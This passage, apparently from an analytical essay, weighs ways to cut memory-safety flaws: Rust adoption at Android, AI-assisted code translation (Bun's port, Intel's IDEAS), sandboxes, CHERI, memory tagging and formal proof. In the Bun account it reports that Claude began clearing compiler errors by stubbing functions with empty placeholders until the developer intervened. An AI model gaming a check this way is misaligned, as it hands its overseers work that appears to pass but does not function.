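An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but only a very large error would remove the difference between Rust and C or C++. The true rate for Rust could easily be five times as high, which would still be a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. A bigger problem is that researchers have had much longer to search the older code. But even if they had so far found only one in 50 of the flaws in the Rust code, its rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

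Unsafe blocks seem to do less harm than critics feared. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If vulnerabilities were as common in those lines as in C, we would expect about 200. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks leave most of Rust's checks on and that reviewers read them more carefully.

Rust also seems to have saved Google work. Reviews of Rust changes took about 25% less time than reviews of C++ changes, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google didn't assign tasks to languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the tasks or the people. Proofs are hard to sell because the developer pays for them and the users benefit, but a measure that saves its developer money avoids this problem.

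### Why it is enough to change new code

Google left most of the old C and C++ code in place. The total number of memory-safety flaws still fell, because people gradually find and repair old ones, and code in a memory-safe language adds few new ones.

Suppose a system has 1,000 memory-safety flaws. Each year its owners repair a fifth of them, and new code adds 200, so the total stays the same. The table shows how the total changes if they write all or half of the new code in a memory-safe language, assuming for simplicity that this code adds no such flaws.

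| Years after the change | All new code is safe | Half of new code is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 900 |
| 5 | 328 | 664 |
| 10 | 107 | 554 |

Android's reported flaws fell by at least 26% a year on average, faster than in either column, even though Google was still adding C++ code. Repairs may have removed more than a fifth of the flaws each year, and other precautions probably helped.

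Better searches for flaws would speed up the decline. If AI let the owners repair half the flaws each year and all new code were safe, only about 31 would be left after five years. They would repair 500 in the first year instead of 200, so users would see a surge of alarming reports while the software was becoming safer. Google's Android update for November 2026 fixed 216 flaws of all kinds, which may be part of such a surge.

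The worst of those 216 also shows the problem with waiting. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), it was a buffer overflow in a C++ file with a copyright date of 2017, and it could let an attacker take over a phone without its owner touching anything. Some flaws survive years of searching, and on phones that no longer get updates they are never fixed. Removing such flaws sooner requires replacing the old code.

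### Half a million lines in eleven days

Until recently, replacing old code usually cost too much. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates that moving it to Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. In May 2026 he did it with Claude in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line, not counting his own time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

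Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, it translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections.

None of the code worked at first, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors. Claude began removing errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, which compile. Sumner stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions. He then had Claude repair the program until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. Those tests make more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they needed no changes to test the Rust version.

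Checking continued after the merge. By July, Bun had been through 11 rounds of security review by an Anthropic tool. Fuzzers had run its parsers, the parts that interpret files, 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Sumner's team knew of 19 things that had worked in Zig but broke in Rust, and had fixed them all. One was a function that reads text two bytes at a time. The Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end, while the Rust version crashed, a difference the existing tests had missed.

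The port also copied an old bug that could make Bun write one place past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program before it wrote there, so the bug caused a crash rather than possible memory corruption.

The new version is not fully memory-safe. About 27,000 of its 780,000 lines are in unsafe blocks, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) described a report that one function discarded information about how long a piece of text would stay in memory. Safe code could then hold a reference to memory that was no longer valid, which soundness is supposed to prevent. The proposed fix was to mark the function unsafe, which warns programmers who call it but doesn't make their calls correct.

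According to the plan for the rewrite, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, 75 of 108 past bugs would not have compiled in a language with Rust's checks. Others, including errors in the timing of memory clean-up, would have been possible in any language.

Outside evidence is limited but favourable. The company Prisma used the new version for a cloud service and found that it behaved better than the last stable release, but said that the unsafe code still needed auditing. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This supports Sumner's claim that many people were already running the port. The port was also 2 to 5% faster in Sumner's tests.

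### From C to Rust, and three standards of success

Much more old software is written in C than in Zig. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes TRACTOR, a research programme that aims to automate the translation and produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports that one team from four universities received $5 million.

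*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports detailed results from another team, at Intel. The team's tool, IDEAS, uses ordinary software to choose one function or data structure at a time and collect the relevant code around it. A language model writes only the translation. The tool forbids unsafe blocks in the translated code and asks the model again if the result doesn't compile. When tests are available, the tool puts each new Rust function into the original C program and runs the tests before moving on, so mistakes show up early.

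Arvinte and Cornelius deliberately left out the tests when they translated a program built on libgit2, a library for managing versions of files. Claude Opus 4.6 turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of safe Rust. It translated the code in about 4,600 pieces, which cost 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in all. Everything compiled, but several commands crashed immediately, and some functions that handle files were empty. A developer then spent eight hours on repairs, along with $6.50 on a cheaper model, after which one of the broken commands gave exactly the same output as the C version on a large project.

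When given tests, the tool produced translations that passed all of them for 75 of 80 small C projects using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and for 70 using GPT-5.4. The projects ranged from 150 to 3,000 lines. Many old libraries have poor tests, so the team had Claude Mythos Preview write new ones for 68 libraries. On average, the new tests for each library exercised 88% of the branches in its code and cost $13. They were as effective as expert-written tests at guiding the translations.

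People can mean very different things when they say that a translation works:

| Standard | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It compiles | The safe parts follow Rust's rules | The libgit2 program compiled but crashed |
| It passes tests | It matches the original on the inputs tested | Bun passed over a million checks, then 19 regressions turned up |
| It is proved equivalent | It matches the original on every input for which the original behaves properly | Neither project proved this |

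The condition in the last row is necessary because a translation shouldn't reproduce the original's memory errors. A faithful translation of the FreeBSD code should give the same results as the original for credentials of up to 96 bytes, but it shouldn't overrun its buffer for longer ones.

A proof of equivalence would have caught Bun's problem with the leftover byte, because it would have had to cover texts of odd length. It also has a large practical advantage over other proofs because the old program serves as most of the specification, so nobody has to work out from scratch what the software should do. But a provably equivalent program keeps any mistakes in the original's logic, so if the C program doesn't check a user's permission, the Rust program won't either.

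Some code can't be rewritten in safe Rust. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that firmware, the software built into a device, often has to use assembly code or control hardware directly, and that there is no Rust compiler for some devices.

### Sandboxes and hardware checks under AI search

An attacker who takes over a sandboxed program still needs a second flaw to get out, but AI can look for that flaw too. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had combined several flaws in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack that escaped the sandbox. Google assigned identifiers to 62 of the model's Chrome findings and patched them. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that 21 could give an attacker control of the process that displays web pages, and 13 could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

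So a single AI model could find more than a dozen ways out of a sandbox in one of the world's most heavily tested programs. PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026) reports that an update on 1 December fixed another 229 flaws in Chrome, 21 of them critical. An Anthropic researcher had reported ten of the critical ones. Several of the 229 involved the use of memory after the program had freed it, which safe Rust prevents.

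A second layer is still worth having because the reductions from fixing flaws in each layer multiply. If any of the 21 flaws could combine with any of the 13, an attacker would have 273 possible pairs. Removing 90% of the flaws in each layer would leave about 3 pairs, a reduction of 99%. Vander Stoep similarly argues that memory-safe languages make every other defence more effective by reducing the number of flaws. Chrome's developers have started switching the parts that read images, fonts and data files to Rust. An alternative is to make the isolating layer small enough to formally verify, as with seL4.

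Hardware can also stop memory errors in programs that nobody has rewritten. In CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, each reference to memory includes the limits of the area it can access. FreeBSD's buffer held 128 bytes, so a CHERI processor would have blocked the attempt to write a 129th. CHERI needs new processors, and developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes adapt them.

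Apple's recent iPhones use a related method called memory tagging, and Intel is developing its own version. The processor gives each small block of memory a tag, typically one of 16, and a reference works only if it carries the same tag. If the tags are random, a stray access has a 1 in 16 chance of getting through, and the chance that two in a row get through is 1 in 256. A failed attempt usually stops the program, which makes guessing easy to detect, but an attacker who learns the tags doesn't have to guess. The Chrome findings are weak evidence of how well hardware checks resist AI, because they come from tests of a sandbox, not these chips.

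Android's one near miss in Rust, a buffer overflow in code for reading images, is limited evidence that run-time checks can stop unknown flaws. Android's memory manager puts inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control. A crash is much better than that on a phone, but it may not be in a machine that must keep running, such as a pump controller.

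### Partial measures and full proof

| Measure | Cost | Time before it protects users | What it rules out | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code in Rust | Training, with savings in review at Google | Years, as old flaws disappear | Most memory errors in new code | None |
| Translating old code | 31 cents a line for Bun, plus an engineer's time | 11 days for Bun, then months of checks | Most memory errors in translated code | Current AI makes it much cheaper |
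| Sandboxes | Redesign, and some loss of speed | A software update, once built | No flaws, but one flaw gives an attacker less | None |
| Hardware checks | New processors | When users replace their devices | Many or most memory errors, even in old C | None |
| Full proof | $362 a line for seL4 and its proof | Years for seL4 | Every violation of the specification | None for small systems; current AI speeds it up |

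The two costs per line aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 figure includes salaries and the design of a new kernel. But the gap is more than a thousandfold, so an organisation with a fixed budget could translate far more code than it could prove correct.

Full proof adds most against flaws that these measures don't prevent. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, 70 of them memory errors, and a rewrite in Rust makes memory errors a thousand times rarer. About 30 flaws remain, nearly all of other kinds, such as missing permission checks. Proving the rewritten program memory-safe would remove less than a tenth of a flaw on average, while a proof about who can read which data could remove some of the other 30. For software already in Rust, it therefore makes sense to focus most proof effort on properties that the compiler doesn't check.

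Memory-safe languages, sandboxes and hardware checks came into use without help from language models. Android's vulnerabilities had fallen by more than three quarters before the current models existed. Current AI mainly helps with the old code that remains, by finding its flaws, translating it and writing tests for the translated code.

The largest programs can be harder to translate because they are harder to test. Bun had a thorough set of tests that could check a version written in any language, but many parts of Linux control particular devices and can be fully tested only on those devices. Without such tests, developers would need to prove that the new code behaves like the old, and for a program as large and tightly connected as Linux, that proof probably has to wait for better AI. The price is a smaller obstacle. Translating Linux's 40 million lines at Bun's price per line would cost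 about $12 million, which is little for software that so many companies depend on.
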